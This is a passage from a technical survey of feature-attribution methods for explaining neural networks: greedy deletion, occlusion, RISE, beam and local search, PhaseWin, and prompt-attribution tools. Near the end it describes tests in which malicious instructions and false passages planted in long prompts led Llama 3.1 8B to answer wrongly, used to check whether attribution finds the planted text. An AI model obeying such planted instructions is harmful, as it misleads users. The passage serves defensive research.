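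He, Rafiey and colleagues (2025) proved in *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* that those edge scores are the same as occlusion's when the graph has no edge weights and a hidden edge counts as zero. EiG-Search therefore has the same blind spot as occlusion. On the four-edge graph it ranks the edges C, D, A, B and returns C, D and A, for which v(S) − v(N∖S) is 0.30. For A, B and C it is 0.70. Apart from a constant, v(S) − v(N∖S) is the combined objective F from the previous section. Scoring each edge by its contribution to F would have put A and B first, but would have taken one more evaluation per edge.

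### Edge gradients, learned masks and occlusion

He and colleagues also connected GNNExplainer to a much simpler method based on gradients. An edge's gradient is the rate at which the output changes as the edge's weight changes. If increasing the weight always raises the output, whatever the weight's current value, the best weight is 1, and if increasing it always lowers the output, the best weight is 0. GNNExplainer then does little more than keep the edges with positive gradients.

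In a test where a one-layer network decides whether a node has more red or blue neighbours, the masks from GNNExplainer and from this simple rule had an average cosine similarity of 0.998 (1 means they point in the same direction). The similarity was 0.85 for a four-layer network that estimates a node's distance from the nearest infected node. On real datasets, an edge's gradient seldom changed sign as the edge's weight varied when the network classified nodes. When it classified whole graphs, nearly every edge's gradient changed sign at some weight between 0 and 1, so the argument doesn't apply there.

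An edge carries a message in each layer, and a search can treat each layer's copy of the edge as a separate feature. In a linear network, the gradient for a copy then equals its occlusion score. Removing several copies from the same layer changes the output by exactly the sum of their scores, so sorting them by score finds the best set, and a greedy search can't improve on it. The effects of removing edges from the input graph may not add up this way, because each removal deletes the edge's copies in every layer, and one path to the target may use several edges.

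In the proof, the output of a linear network is a sum over all the paths that lead to the target. Greedy deletion of input edges is reliable when nodes add up their messages and every path contributes a positive amount. Removing an edge breaks every path through it, and each path can break only once, so the drop from removing a given edge shrinks or stays the same as other edges are removed. The total drop in the output, measured before conversion to a probability, is therefore monotone and submodular, which guarantees that greedy deletion achieves at least 63 per cent of the largest drop possible for the same number of edges. The guarantee fails for edges like A and B when the network has a nonlinear step, such as a unit that reaches its maximum as soon as either message arrives.

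He and colleagues used random edge scores in their experiments to measure how similar explanations are, not how well they work. They also cite a 2022 finding by Agarwal and colleagues that, on some datasets, existing methods may not reliably give more faithful explanations than edges picked at random. The GreeDy experiments didn't compare greedy edge search with random subsets of the same size, so they can't show whether this finding applies to greedy search.

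## Comparison with random masks

A greedy search should choose better than chance. Papers use random masks in three ways and often call all of them a random baseline. The simplest draws one random subset of the same size as the explanation, which is easy to beat. Random search draws many subsets, evaluates each and keeps the best. It can use as many model evaluations as the greedy search, and can then be difficult to beat. Other methods average over random masks to give each feature a score.

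### One random subset

Hiding a random pair of edges in the four-edge graph lowers the score by 0.25 on average over the six pairs. Greedy deletion hides C and D, which lowers the score by 0.3, only slightly better than the average.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, turn this comparison into a statistical test for explanations of language models. They draw 50 random sets with as many tokens as the explanation and report the explanation's win rate, the share of those sets that it beats. Chance level is 50 per cent, and they call an explanation faithful if its win rate is above 60 per cent. C and D beat four of the six possible pairs on score drop, a win rate of 67 per cent, even though hiding A and B would lower the score twice as much. So a high win rate shows that a set is better than chance, but not that it is close to the best.

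Many explanations fail even this test. Basu and Chakraborty kept the top 20 per cent of tokens ranked by a model's attention weights or gradients, deleted the rest, and measured how much of the score remained. They tested seven language models with up to 8 billion parameters on four English datasets. The win rate was below 50 per cent in 18 of the 56 combinations of model, dataset and ranking method. Most of these 18 used gradients, which often ranked words like "a" at the start of a sentence above the words that carried the sentiment. Both methods rank tokens quickly, without a search, so these results don't show how a greedy search would do.

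The result also depends on the replacement value. For Llama 3.2 on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the attention-based explanations had a win rate of 86.4 per cent when the other tokens were deleted, but 42.6 per cent when they were replaced with tokens from other examples.

Without a random baseline, a large score drop can be misleading. Basu and Chakraborty also tested explanations that select steps in the written reasoning of ten large models. With Llama-70B on commonsense questions, removing the selected steps gave a high comprehensiveness of 0.95, but the selected steps beat only 19 per cent of random selections, because removing almost any steps lowered the score by a similar amount.

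A single random ranking can beat established methods. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, a random ranking of the words in long film reviews scored 0.707 on a measure of sufficiency, ahead of three of the seven methods tested. On short film-review sentences, random ranking came last with 0.595. The difference may arise because long reviews repeat their verdict, so a random selection of words is likely to include some evidence for it.

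In Chowdhury and Manocha's recent experiments on reasoning steps, models kept their answer far more often after greedy removal than after random removal. But a greedy search has to run the model on many subsets before choosing one, while a random subset can be chosen without running the model.

### Random search at equal cost

Greedy deletion took seven evaluations to choose C and D. If we use those seven evaluations on random pairs, allowing repeats, the chance of drawing A and B at least once is

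1 − (5/6)^7 = 0.72.

The best of the seven random pairs lowers the score by 0.51 on average, compared with 0.3 for greedy deletion. Random search does better on this graph mainly because there are only six possible pairs.

Now suppose the graph has 50 edges. A and B are still redundant and worth 0.6 together, and each of the other 48 has a small separate effect. Greedy deletion takes 50 + 49 = 99 evaluations to choose two edges, and it still misses A and B. Random search that tries 99 of the 1,225 possible pairs has only about an 8 per cent chance of including A and B. Greedy deletion does find the best pair among the other 48 edges, while random search has the same 8 per cent chance of finding that pair.

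The best of R random subsets is among the top fraction q of all subsets with probability 1 − (1 − q)^R. With 1,000 draws, the chance of finding a subset in the top 0.3 per cent is 95 per cent, however many features there are. This is enough if many subsets are nearly as good as the best, but not if good subsets are rare. If each subset contains 10 of 100 features, the top 0.3 per cent still includes about 50 billion subsets.

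How rare successful masks are can depend on the objective. Suppose a text has 100 words, and any one of five particular words is enough for the network's prediction. If the goal is to preserve the prediction while keeping only ten words, a random set needs to include at least one of the five. This happens 42 per cent of the time, so random search usually succeeds within a few draws. If the goal is to change the prediction by removing ten words, the set must include all five. Only about one random set in 300,000 does, so 1,000 draws have about a 0.3 per cent chance of success.

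### Averaging over random masks

RISE, the method by Petsiuk and colleagues that introduced the insertion and deletion curves, uses random masks to score features. It evaluates the network on random sets S₁, …, S_R, each of which keeps a given feature with probability p. The importance of feature i is

(1/(pR)) × the sum of v(S_j) over all the sets S_j that contain i.

About pR of the sets contain i, so this estimates the network's mean score when i is visible, as *Explaining by Removing* points out.

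If each of the four edges is visible half the time, the exact importances are 0.80 for A and B, 0.75 for C and 0.70 for D. RISE therefore ranks A and B first, which gives the best possible deletion area of 0.49. Occlusion and greedy deletion missed this pair because they began with both edges visible. Half of RISE's masks hide B, and in those masks A makes a difference of 0.6. The ranking works less well for choosing which edges to keep, because A and C are a better pair to keep.

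RISE can also fail when there is more redundancy. Suppose we add a fifth edge, X, that can substitute for A or B. Hiding A now matters only when B and X are both hidden, which happens in a quarter of the masks, so its average effect falls to 0.15. C's effect is still 0.2. The top three edges are then C and two of the three alternatives, and hiding them lowers the score by only 0.2, whereas hiding A, B and X would lower it by 0.6.

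RISE also has to estimate these averages from a limited number of masks. In the four-edge graph, the gap between the importances of A and C is 0.05. With the formula above, it takes about 1,500 random masks to make this gap twice as large as its standard error. Much of the noise comes from dividing by the expected number of masks that contain each edge. Dividing by the actual number would reduce the requirement to about 200. (There are only 16 different masks, so evaluating each of them once would give the exact answer.)

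For images, Petsiuk and colleagues don't mask each pixel independently, because small pixel changes can have large and misleading effects, and because so many possible masks would need more samples. They follow three steps:

1. Draw a 7 × 7 grid in which each cell is visible or hidden with equal probability.
2. Enlarge the grid to slightly more than the size of the image, blending smoothly between neighbouring cells.
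3. Crop it to the size of the image at a random position, so that the cell boundaries move from mask to mask.

The RISE experiments used 4,000 masks per image for the VGG16 network and 8,000 for ResNet50. Some of the resulting maps were still noisy, especially when objects varied in size. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) still describes RISE as typically needing thousands of masks.

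On ResNet50, RISE did better than occlusion with a sliding square on both deletion area (0.108 versus 0.142) and insertion area (0.727 versus 0.662). The square was 64 pixels wide and moved 8 pixels at a time, which gives only 441 positions on the image. RISE used about 18 times as many evaluations, so some of its advantage may come from the extra computation.

### Beam search on sentiment classification

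Zhou and Shah argue that if comprehensiveness and sufficiency are the right measures of an explanation, we should search for the ranking that does best on them. They subtract average sufficiency from average comprehensiveness, so a higher difference is better. If S contains the top-ranked words at some point in the ranking, that point contributes

[v(N) − v(N∖S)] − [v(N) − v(S)] = v(S) − v(N∖S).

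Apart from a constant, this is the combined objective F from earlier. Zhou and Shah build the ranking with a beam search of width B:

1. Start with an empty ranking.
2. Extend every ranking in the beam by each word it doesn't yet contain.
3. Calculate v(S) − v(N∖S) for each extended ranking and add it to that ranking's running total.
4. Keep the B rankings with the highest totals, and repeat until they contain every word.
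5. Return the ranking with the highest total.

With B = 1, this is a plain greedy search, though on the combined objective and not on the score drop alone. They tested it on a RoBERTa network that classified film-review sentences with an average length of 19 words:

| Method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Difference | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam width 1 | 0.717 | 0.020 | 0.697 | 0.38 |
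| Beam width 5 | 0.731 | 0.020 | 0.711 | 0.77 |
| Beam width 10 | 0.734 | 0.020 | 0.714 | 1.15 |
| Beam width 100 | 0.740 | 0.020 | 0.720 | 4.37 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 0.649 | 4.75 |

Plain greedy search beat LIME, the best of the standard methods, in less than a tenth of the time. Increasing the width to 100 added only 0.023. Occlusion had a difference of 0.469, well below greedy search. This comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of rescoring the words after each choice, because occlusion also ignores how well words work when kept.

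The small gain from a wider beam fits the earlier result about F. If words interacted only in pairs, F would be additive and a width of 1 would find the best ranking. The gain shows that some interactions involve three or more words, but they seem to matter little for this network and these sentences.

In Zhou and Shah's experiment, a random ranking had a difference of 0.006. This result gives no information about the network, because the differences for random rankings average exactly zero on any network. Reversing a ranking swaps the kept and hidden sets, which changes the sign of the difference, so each ranking cancels with its reverse.

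Zhou and Shah didn't test random search. For a 19-word sentence, greedy search takes 380 evaluations, counting two for each candidate word. Scoring one complete ranking takes 38, so random search could try ten rankings with the same number of evaluations. If a single word decides the prediction, greedy search puts it first, and the difference is 0.9 times the word's effect on the score. The best of ten random rankings puts it between second and third place on average, for a difference of about 0.77 times the effect. Random search would therefore come much closer to greedy search than a single random ranking would, although it would do worse if the prediction depended on several words.

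### When the beam has to be wide

*Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) used a similar beam search to find the highest and lowest average score drop that any ranking can achieve. It tested twelve networks based on BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, all from 2020 or earlier. On texts of up to 12 words, a beam width of 5 ordered the networks and explanation methods almost exactly as an exhaustive search did. On longer texts, the results stabilised at a width of 5 for most datasets, but the news articles in AG-News needed a width of 1,000.

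Text length can't explain this, since the news articles were shorter than the restaurant and film reviews in two of the other datasets. Edin and colleagues suggest that some features affect the prediction only when the search removes them together, but they didn't test this. The 50-edge graph shows how this could happen. Hiding A alone has no effect, while hiding any of the other 48 edges does, so A drops out after the first round unless the beam is at least 49 wide. Zhou and Shah's objective avoids this particular problem because it also measures the effect of each edge without the others, so the search can detect the importance of A and B separately.

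The highest achievable score also matters when we judge a method against chance. The best possible average drop was about 0.3 for one network and about 0.8 for another, so a method with an average drop of 0.25 would be nearly optimal on the first and poor on the second. Finding these limits takes about B × n² evaluations for n words, where B is the search width. With a width of 5, the search took around a minute for 100 words on a BERT network and about ten minutes for 512 tokens.

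### Search methods with the same budget

Hase and colleagues allowed random search the same number of passes through the network as most other methods, about 1,000 forward and backward passes per explanation. They compared the methods on six text datasets, using 500 test examples from each and ten separately trained BERT networks. Each explanation selected a set of 5, 10, 20 or 50 per cent of the tokens, and the results below are averages over these sizes.

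The method that performed best was parallel local search, which runs ten searches of 100 evaluations each:

1. Each search starts from a random set of the required size.
2. It proposes a new set by exchanging one token in the set for one outside it. If one of the ten searches has already tried that set, it makes further exchanges until it reaches a new one.
3. It evaluates the new set and moves to it only if it is better than the current one.
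4. When the budget runs out, the method returns the best set found by any of the searches.

Unlike greedy deletion, local search can reverse an earlier choice, but it can still get stuck. In the four-edge graph, exchanging either C or D for A or B reduces the drop from 0.3 to 0.2 or less, so a search at C and D rejects all four exchanges and stops, even though two exchanges together would reach A and B. Getting stuck is less likely in a longer text. A set of 10 tokens out of 100 has 900 neighbours, far more than one search can try, so it helps to start from ten different places.

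These are the results for networks with ordinary training on five of the datasets, in percentage points:

| Dataset | Average length in tokens | Sufficiency: LIME | Random search | Local search | Comprehensiveness: LIME | Random search | Local search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 24 | 20.0 | −1.5 | −1.7 | 82.2 | 87.4 | 88.0 |
| BoolQ | 120 | 2.2 | −0.6 | −1.2 | 52.0 | 55.8 | 72.8 |
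| FEVER | 279 | −0.2 | −1.5 | −2.0 | 33.9 | 32.5 | 37.7 |
| MultiRC | 315 | −5.2 | −7.4 | −10.2 | 39.8 | 35.3 | 40.0 |
| Evidence Inference | 482 | −16.1 | −17.1 | −20.8 | 47.6 | 42.8 | 56.3 |

Hase and colleagues also tested networks trained on partly masked texts, giving ten comparisons for each measure. Random search beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of the ten, by up to 21.5 points. Local search was the only method that consistently beat random search, by up to 7.6 points on sufficiency and 17 on comprehensiveness.

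On comprehensiveness, LIME beat random search in seven of the ten comparisons. Both methods test random masks, but LIME fits one model to all the results, while random search keeps only the best set. Combining the results can help, as in the text with five interchangeable words. If each word is hidden half the time, about 31 of 1,000 random masks hide all five and make the score drop sharply. Only about half of those 31 masks hide any given irrelevant word, so comparing the masks identifies the five that matter. Random search would almost never draw all five together in a set of ten.

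The texts in the sixth dataset, SST-2, were short enough for exhaustive search. Random search reached a comprehensiveness of 56.11, local search 56.28 and exhaustive search 56.29, compared with 52.42 for LIME. The result for random search isn't surprising, because there are only 252 ways to choose five tokens out of ten, and 1,000 random draws have a 98 per cent chance of including any particular one.

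With only 250 evaluations for each set size, local search lost much of its advantage. It was significantly better than random search in seven of 24 comparisons and significantly worse in one. For networks with ordinary training on FEVER, random search reached a comprehensiveness of 29.1, compared with 25.8 for local search. Each of the ten local searches had only 25 evaluations, too few to improve a random starting set much in a long document.

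Methods that use the same number of passes can also differ in running time. For one set size, explaining 500 Evidence Inference documents took five hours with random search or local search and two and a half hours with LIME.

The comparison did not include plain greedy deletion. The closest method tested was Taylor search, which uses gradients to predict which exchange of two tokens will help most and keeps several sets at each step. It did worse than random search in 23 of the 24 comparisons across the six datasets and beat it by only 0.2 points in the other. This is weak evidence against greedy deletion, which measures the effect of each removal instead of predicting it from gradients. Local search, which also measures each change before accepting it, beat random search.

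### Why the two studies are compatible

Zhou and Shah found that a plain greedy search did far better than a random ranking, while Hase and colleagues found that most methods couldn't consistently beat random search. But the studies used different random baselines. Zhou and Shah drew a ranking at random, while Hase and colleagues drew up to 1,000 random sets and kept the best.

The texts also differed in length. A greedy search can rank a 19-word sentence in 380 evaluations, but on a 482-token document, greedy deletion would use nearly all of a 1,000-evaluation budget to hide two tokens. Hiding 5 per cent of the document, or 25 tokens, would take 11,750 evaluations. Greedy deletion would therefore have run out of budget long before finishing even the smallest set on FEVER, MultiRC and Evidence Inference, the three datasets with the longest texts. On BoolQ it could have finished the smallest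 set, since hiding 6 of 120 tokens takes 705 evaluations, but not the larger ones. On SNLI it could have finished every size, because hiding half of a 24-token text takes 222 evaluations.

Both studies found that searching directly for a high score can beat LIME on short texts. Neither compared plain greedy search with random search with equal compute, so they don't show which of the two is better.

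### Evidence from newer models

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared methods of choosing which features to remove, using the same number of evaluations for each. The comparison included two language models, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, each with 8 billion parameters. The two main methods used the same random masks. One fitted a linear model, in which each feature has a fixed effect. The other, ProxySPEX, fitted a series of small decision trees, which can represent interactions, and then calculated which features to remove for the largest predicted change. Removing ProxySPEX's chosen features from the real inputs changed the output over 20 per cent more than removing the linear model's.

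On the graph with three interchangeable edges, a linear model makes the same mistake as RISE and removes C and two of the interchangeable edges. A model with interactions can predict that removing all three interchangeable edges causes a much larger drop.

Butler and colleagues used 8n log₂ n masks for n features, or about 5,300 for 100 features. A full greedy sweep of 100 features would take 5,050 masks. For inputs of up to about that size, a sweep would have needed no more masks than they used. Every input in their image-captioning task was that small, and so were the shorter inputs in a question-answering task with 64 to 128 sentences. They didn't test greedy deletion or random search.

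They also found that large interactions usually come with simpler ones. For 20 examples from a sentiment task and the image-captioning task, they removed one feature at a time from each of the strongest interactions, and more than 80 per cent of the resulting smaller combinations were also among the strongest. This pattern makes it easier to detect features by averaging over random masks, but doesn't guarantee that greedy deletion will find them. A and B fit it, since each has an average effect of 0.3 over random masks, but hiding either one from the full graph changes nothing.

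Greedy search beat a small random search in Yu and Ha's 2026 experiments on graphs, but it used more evaluations. How the two compare with the same number of evaluations is still unknown.

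## Reducing the number of model evaluations

A greedy search that ranks n features takes n(n + 1)/2 model evaluations, so doubling the number of features roughly quadruples the work. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, have 32 × 32 = 1,024 pixels, and backward selection over the pixels of one image takes 524,800 evaluations. An image of 299 × 299 pixels, a common input size for classifiers of larger photographs, takes about 4 billion evaluations, or about 46 days at 1,000 evaluations a second.

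Running the evaluations within a round in parallel saves time but doesn't reduce their number. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, took 30 to 60 seconds for each CIFAR-10 image, which is 9,000 to 17,000 evaluations a second. At that speed, the larger image would still take three to five days. The rounds have to run in sequence, whereas methods that average over random masks can draw all their masks at the start.

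### Grouping pixels into regions

The simplest way to reduce evaluations is to search over fewer, larger features. Fully ranking the 50,176 pixels of a 224 × 224 image takes 1.26 billion evaluations, while ranking 49 regions takes 1,225.

Chen and colleagues recommend three ways of dividing an image for their method LIMA: a grid of square patches, superpixels (clusters of neighbouring pixels that look alike), or regions from Segment Anything, a model that outlines objects. The third includes an extra step to separate outlines that overlap.

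A search over regions cannot separate the pixels inside a region. If one region contains a bird's beak and some sky, the search has to keep both or hide both. Finer regions can give better explanations but require many more evaluations. When Gu and colleagues ran a greedy search on the object detector Grounding DINO, going from 50 regions to 100 raised the average insertion area from 0.520 to 0.546 and quadrupled the number of evaluations.

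### Ordering pixels by gradient

Carter and colleagues kept single pixels as features but replaced most of the evaluations with gradients. Their method, Batched Gradient SIS, is a faster form of the search for sufficient input subsets:

1. Start with every pixel visible.
2. Run the network forwards and backwards once. This gives the gradient of the score with respect to the mask, which estimates how hiding each pixel would change the score.
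3. Hide the 100 visible pixels with the most favourable estimates, meaning those whose loss should raise the score most or lower it least.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every pixel is hidden.
5. Restore the groups of 100 in reverse order until the score reaches the threshold.

For a 299 × 299 image, this takes 895 gradient calculations, while backward selection takes 4 billion model evaluations. Carter and colleagues processed 32 images in one to two minutes on ten GPUs.

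The method needs gradients, so it doesn't work on a model that returns only scores. The set it returns is always sufficient, because step 5 checks the score, but it may be larger than the one backward selection finds. In the four-edge graph, for example, the gradients for A and B are both zero when all the edges are visible, because each can replace the other. A search that hides two edges at a time therefore hides A and B together in the first round. With a threshold of 0.6, it then has to restore all four edges, although B alone scores 0.65. Hiding one edge at a time avoids this mistake, because the gradient for B changes once A is hidden.

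Using gradients can change the result even without batches. When Carter and colleagues ran the method one pixel at a time on CIFAR-10, it selected pixels near the edges of the images more often than ordinary backward selection did.

### Lazy and stochastic greedy selection

Lazy greedy selection, an older shortcut from research on submodular functions, avoids rescoring features that can't have the highest gain. Michel Minoux published it in 1978. The search stores each feature's gain from the last time it was scored. In each round, it rescores the feature with the highest stored gain. If the new gain is at least as high as every other stored gain, the search selects that feature. Otherwise it stores the new gain and rescores the feature that now has the highest stored gain.

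If the function is submodular, gains can only shrink, so a stored gain is never too low and the search makes the same choices as ordinary greedy search (apart from ties). Forward selection on the four-edge graph takes 8 evaluations this way instead of 10. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PhaseWin Search Framework Enable Efficient Object-Level Interpretation*, put the usual amount of computation at about 70 per cent of that for ordinary greedy search, a speed-up of only 1.3 times.

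The shortcut can fail when hiding one input increases the gain from hiding another. Suppose that hiding A lowers the score by 0.3, hiding C always lowers it by 0.2, and hiding B lowers it by 0.05 at first but by 0.6 once A is hidden. Greedy deletion hides A and then B. The lazy version hides A, rescores C, and then hides C because 0.2 is still more than the 0.05 stored for B. The combined objective of many image methods isn't submodular unless it is additive, so the shortcut can fail for those methods too.

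Stochastic greedy selection draws a random sample of the remaining features in each round and selects the best one in the sample. If it samples a fifth of the remaining features each time, ranking 50 regions takes 275 evaluations instead of 1,275. This works well when only the final set matters, because a good feature left out of one sample can still be selected in a later round. Chen and colleagues consider it unsuitable for ranking, where the order also matters. If one region determines the prediction, ordinary greedy search can rank it first, while the sampled version ranks it about fifth on average.

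### Searching from both ends

LIMA builds its ranking from the front and the back at once. Each round has two steps:

1. Score every unranked region together with those already at the front, and add the best one to the front.
2. Take the eight regions that scored worst in step 1. Score each of them together with the regions already at the back, and add the worst one to the back.

Each round ranks two regions with only slightly more evaluations than ranking one would take. With 49 regions, the search scores 805 candidates instead of 1,225. Chen and colleagues measured a speed-up of 1.6 times. The number of evaluations still grows quadratically with the number of regions, and the saving can't exceed a factor of two however many regions there are.

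The drawback is that the search judges the weakest regions early, when few others are visible. Suppose region A helps only when B is visible, and B is the best region by itself. Forward selection picks B first and might pick A second. A two-ended search on the same score also puts B first, but may put A last in the same round. LIMA's objective reduces this risk because it also measures the effect of removing A from the full image. Chen and colleagues present the method as a practical heuristic, without a guarantee.

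### How PhaseWin works

PhaseWin saves more by rescoring only the regions that looked promising in a recent scan. It works in phases:

1. **Global scan.** Score every remaining region by how much it would add to the objective.
2. **Anchor.** Select the region with the largest gain. This gain becomes the reference for the phase.
3. **Pruning.** Compare the other gains from the scan with two fixed fractions of the reference. Regions above the higher threshold enter a pool for this phase, those below the lower one are discarded, and the rest wait for the next phase.
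4. **Window.** Sort the pool by gain and place the best regions in a window, usually of 16. Rescore one or more of them, now that the anchor is selected. Accept a region or postpone it to try others first. After each acceptance, update the reference and refill the window from the pool.
5. **Exit.** If a rescored gain falls below a set fraction of the reference, end the phase and start again with a new scan.

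On the four-edge graph, the combined objective gives A and B gains of 0.6, C a gain of 0.4 and D a gain of 0.2. Suppose the pool and exit thresholds are both half the reference, and the search never postpones a region. The scan scores all four edges and selects A. The search puts B and C in the pool, rescores them and accepts both. It leaves D to be scored in the second phase. This takes seven scorings, compared with ten for greedy search.

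The exit rule matters when selecting one region sharply reduces another's gain. If the objective were only the score of the kept edges, B would have a gain of 0.6 in the scan but zero once A was selected. The remaining gains from that scan would then be unreliable, so the rule would end the phase.

The simplest rule for choosing what to rescore selects only the top region in the window, while other rules select several close competitors. Each decision can change the next, so parts of PhaseWin run in sequence, whereas greedy search could run a whole round in parallel. Halving the number of evaluations therefore may not halve the running time.

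### When the cost is linear

In the 2026 version, Gu and colleagues prove a linear cost under the block model described earlier, in which a region adds a lot if it opens a new block and at most ε otherwise. They assume that opening a block always adds more than ε. As long as the scan includes a region from an unopened block, the anchor must then open a new block. With q blocks, there can be at most q phases of this kind, plus a final one. Each phase takes up to n scorings for the scan and up to n × f for the window, where f depends on the window size. The total is at most of the order of

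(q + 1) × n × (f + 1).

If the window size and the number of blocks stay fixed, the number of model evaluations grows linearly with n. This assumption suits an image in which finer segmentation only cuts the same few objects into more pieces.

However, the combined objective meets the assumption about ε only if every block is a single region, and in that case the bound is quadratic again. The claim that the number of model evaluations grows linearly therefore rests on measurements.

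Gu and colleagues tested this on Grounding DINO with a window of 16 and a fixed exit rule:

| Regions | Greedy search | PhaseWin |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2,549 | 537 |
| 64 | 4,133 | 707 |
| 100 | 10,100 | 1,193 |

The numbers are average counts of model evaluations. Scoring one region takes two evaluations because the combined objective uses the network's score with the selected regions kept and with them removed. Doubling the number of regions from 50 to 100 multiplied the number of evaluations by 4.0 for greedy search and by 2.2 for PhaseWin, whose growth is close to linear.

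The main experiments used different settings for 100 regions, with a window of 32 and a lower exit cut-off. With these settings, PhaseWin took 2,853 evaluations, 5.3 times as many as with 50 regions. The explanation quality reported for 100 regions comes from these runs, which used more evaluations.

### Results on image classifiers

The largest test used ImageNet photographs and three classifiers, all from 2021 or earlier. These are the results for one of them, CLIP ViT-L/14, on 5,000 correctly classified images with 50 regions requested for each:

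| Method | Insertion area (higher is better) | Deletion area (lower is better) | Model evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 0.824 | 0.139 | 1,736 |
| PhaseWin | 0.799 | 0.163 | 872 |
| HSIC | 0.676 | 0.262 | 1,536 |
| RISE | 0.636 | 0.316 | 5,000 |

HSIC, like RISE, runs the network on random masks, but it measures the statistical dependence between each part of the mask and the output. PhaseWin kept 97 per cent of greedy search's insertion area with half the evaluations. (Ranking 50 regions greedily should take 2,550, so the segmentation probably produced only about 41 regions per image.)

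Greedy search also beat RISE by a wide margin with about a third of the evaluations. Part of this advantage comes from the test, because the search directly maximises the scores that the two curves measure. RISE also used its own smooth masks, and Gu and colleagues converted its pixel map into a ranking of regions. They didn't test random search over the same regions, so the result shows only that greedy search beats averaging over RISE's masks.

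The gap between PhaseWin and greedy search was larger when the classifier was wrong and the search looked for evidence of the correct class. For CLIP ViT-L/14, the insertion areas were 0.483 for greedy search, 0.429 for PhaseWin and 0.199 for RISE. On average across all three classifiers and both correct and incorrect predictions, PhaseWin reached 92.5 per cent of greedy search's insertion area with 955 evaluations instead of 1,745.

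Greedy search led PhaseWin by an average of 4.1 percentage points across 27,000 comparisons, but over half of its total advantage came from the 13 per cent of cases where it led by more than 10 points. Gu and colleagues attribute these large gaps to segmentation that splits the evidence into fragments too small to score reliably. Using fewer regions largely closed the gap on the three worst images, but three images are too few to confirm the explanation. Greedy search did find the fragments by rescoring every region, a step PhaseWin skips.

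### Results on detection and captioning

For object detectors, the reduction in evaluations depended heavily on the network. The table gives insertion areas for correct predictions by Grounding DINO, with the average number of evaluations in brackets. COCO contains common objects, the task in RefCOCO is to find the object that a phrase describes, and the LVIS test used rare categories.

| Method | COCO | RefCOCO | LVIS |
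|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, 50 regions | 0.520 (2,549) | 0.728 (2,291) | 0.341 (2,545) |
| PhaseWin, 50 regions | 0.479 (537) | 0.701 (630) | 0.307 (466) |
| Greedy, 100 regions | 0.546 (10,100) | 0.742 (10,100) | 0.370 (10,100) |
| PhaseWin, 100 regions | 0.514 (2,853) | 0.738 (3,383) | 0.336 (2,727) |
| RISE | 0.441 (5,000) | 0.618 (5,000) | 0.281 (5,000) |

The 2025 paper summarises PhaseWin's performance as over 95 per cent of greedy search's quality with about 20 per cent of the evaluations. In this table, PhaseWin exceeds 95 per cent only on RefCOCO, where it uses 28 to 33 per cent of the evaluations. On COCO and LVIS, it keeps 90 to 94 per cent of the quality.

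Using fewer, larger regions can be just as effective as using a faster search. On COCO and LVIS, plain greedy search with 50 regions had a higher insertion area than PhaseWin with 100 and took fewer evaluations. PhaseWin had a higher insertion area only on RefCOCO, where it took about 1,100 more evaluations.

PhaseWin sometimes beat greedy search on the model's failures. For COCO objects that Grounding DINO had missed, its insertion area with 100 regions was 0.216, compared with 0.210 for greedy search, and it used about a fifth as many evaluations. On missed LVIS objects it did worse than greedy search, with 0.094 compared with 0.116.

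On a second detector, Florence-2, PhaseWin matched greedy search almost exactly but saved only 14 per cent of the evaluations on COCO and 8 per cent on RefCOCO. Gu and colleagues attribute the small savings to the network's increasing returns, which make gains from an earlier scan less useful for deciding which regions to skip.

The captioning test used 275 images and two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, a 2025 model that describes images in text. The score was the average probability of selected words in the caption. For the smaller model, with 64 regions, the insertion area was 0.641 for greedy search (4,169 evaluations), 0.635 for PhaseWin (1,413) and 0.561 for RISE (5,000). For the larger model, the areas were 0.628, 0.616 and 0.554 in the same order, and PhaseWin needed about half as many evaluations as greedy search.

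### Long prompts to language models

When a language model answers a question from a long document, the features are usually sentences or passages, and the score is the probability of the model's original answer. There may be only a few hundred features, but each evaluation can require the model to process thousands of words. The total compute therefore depends on the length of the masked prompts as well as their number.

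Like LIME, *ContextCite* (2024) fits a linear model to the results of random masks rather than searching over subsets. The model has one weight per sentence and is fitted with LASSO, which penalises large weights and sets many of them to zero. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025), which uses the same procedure, explains that LASSO can work with fewer masks than there are features because an answer often depends on only a few features.

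Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, speed up occlusion. Two of their techniques reduce the cost of each evaluation:

- **Caching.** A language model's internal results for a word depend only on the words before it. If the search hides the 50th sentence, it can reuse the results for the first 49. This halves the work in theory and gave a speed-up of about 1.6 times in practice, with almost no change to the scores.
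- **A smaller model.** A model with 8 billion parameters estimates how hiding each sentence would affect the answer of a model with 70 billion. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.94.

A third technique hides whole paragraphs first, keeps the most important ones, and then tests only their sentences. For a prompt with ten paragraphs of ten sentences each, keeping two paragraphs cuts the number of evaluations from 101 to 32, and most of those 32 use a prompt a fifth as long as the original.

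Combining the techniques made occlusion over 300 times faster. Caching would also help a greedy search, since many of its masked prompts begin with the same text. But AttriBoT still approximates occlusion, so it can miss two paragraphs that each support the answer independently. Liu and colleagues' evaluation couldn't reveal this problem because it mainly measured how well a method recovered the highest occlusion scores.

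*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) does search over subsets. To find the K most important passages, it divides the prompt into slightly more than K groups and scores each one. It keeps the K highest-scoring groups, splits each in half, and repeats until every group is a single passage. The scores can be Shapley values, which TracLLM estimates by adding the groups to the prompt in different random orders. With 200 passages and K = 5, using one random order per round takes about 58 evaluations in total, compared with 200 for scoring the passages without grouping them. Like a greedy search, TracLLM can't recover a passage after discarding the group that contains it.

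Wang and colleagues tested the methods on prompts containing planted text that made Llama 3.1 8B, a model from 2024, give a wrong answer. In one test, they inserted the same malicious instruction five times into documents averaging 11,000 words. In the other, up to five of 50 retrieved passages contained false information. Precision is the share of selected passages that were planted:

| Method | Inserted instructions: precision | Seconds | False passages: precision | Seconds |
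|---|---|---|---|---|
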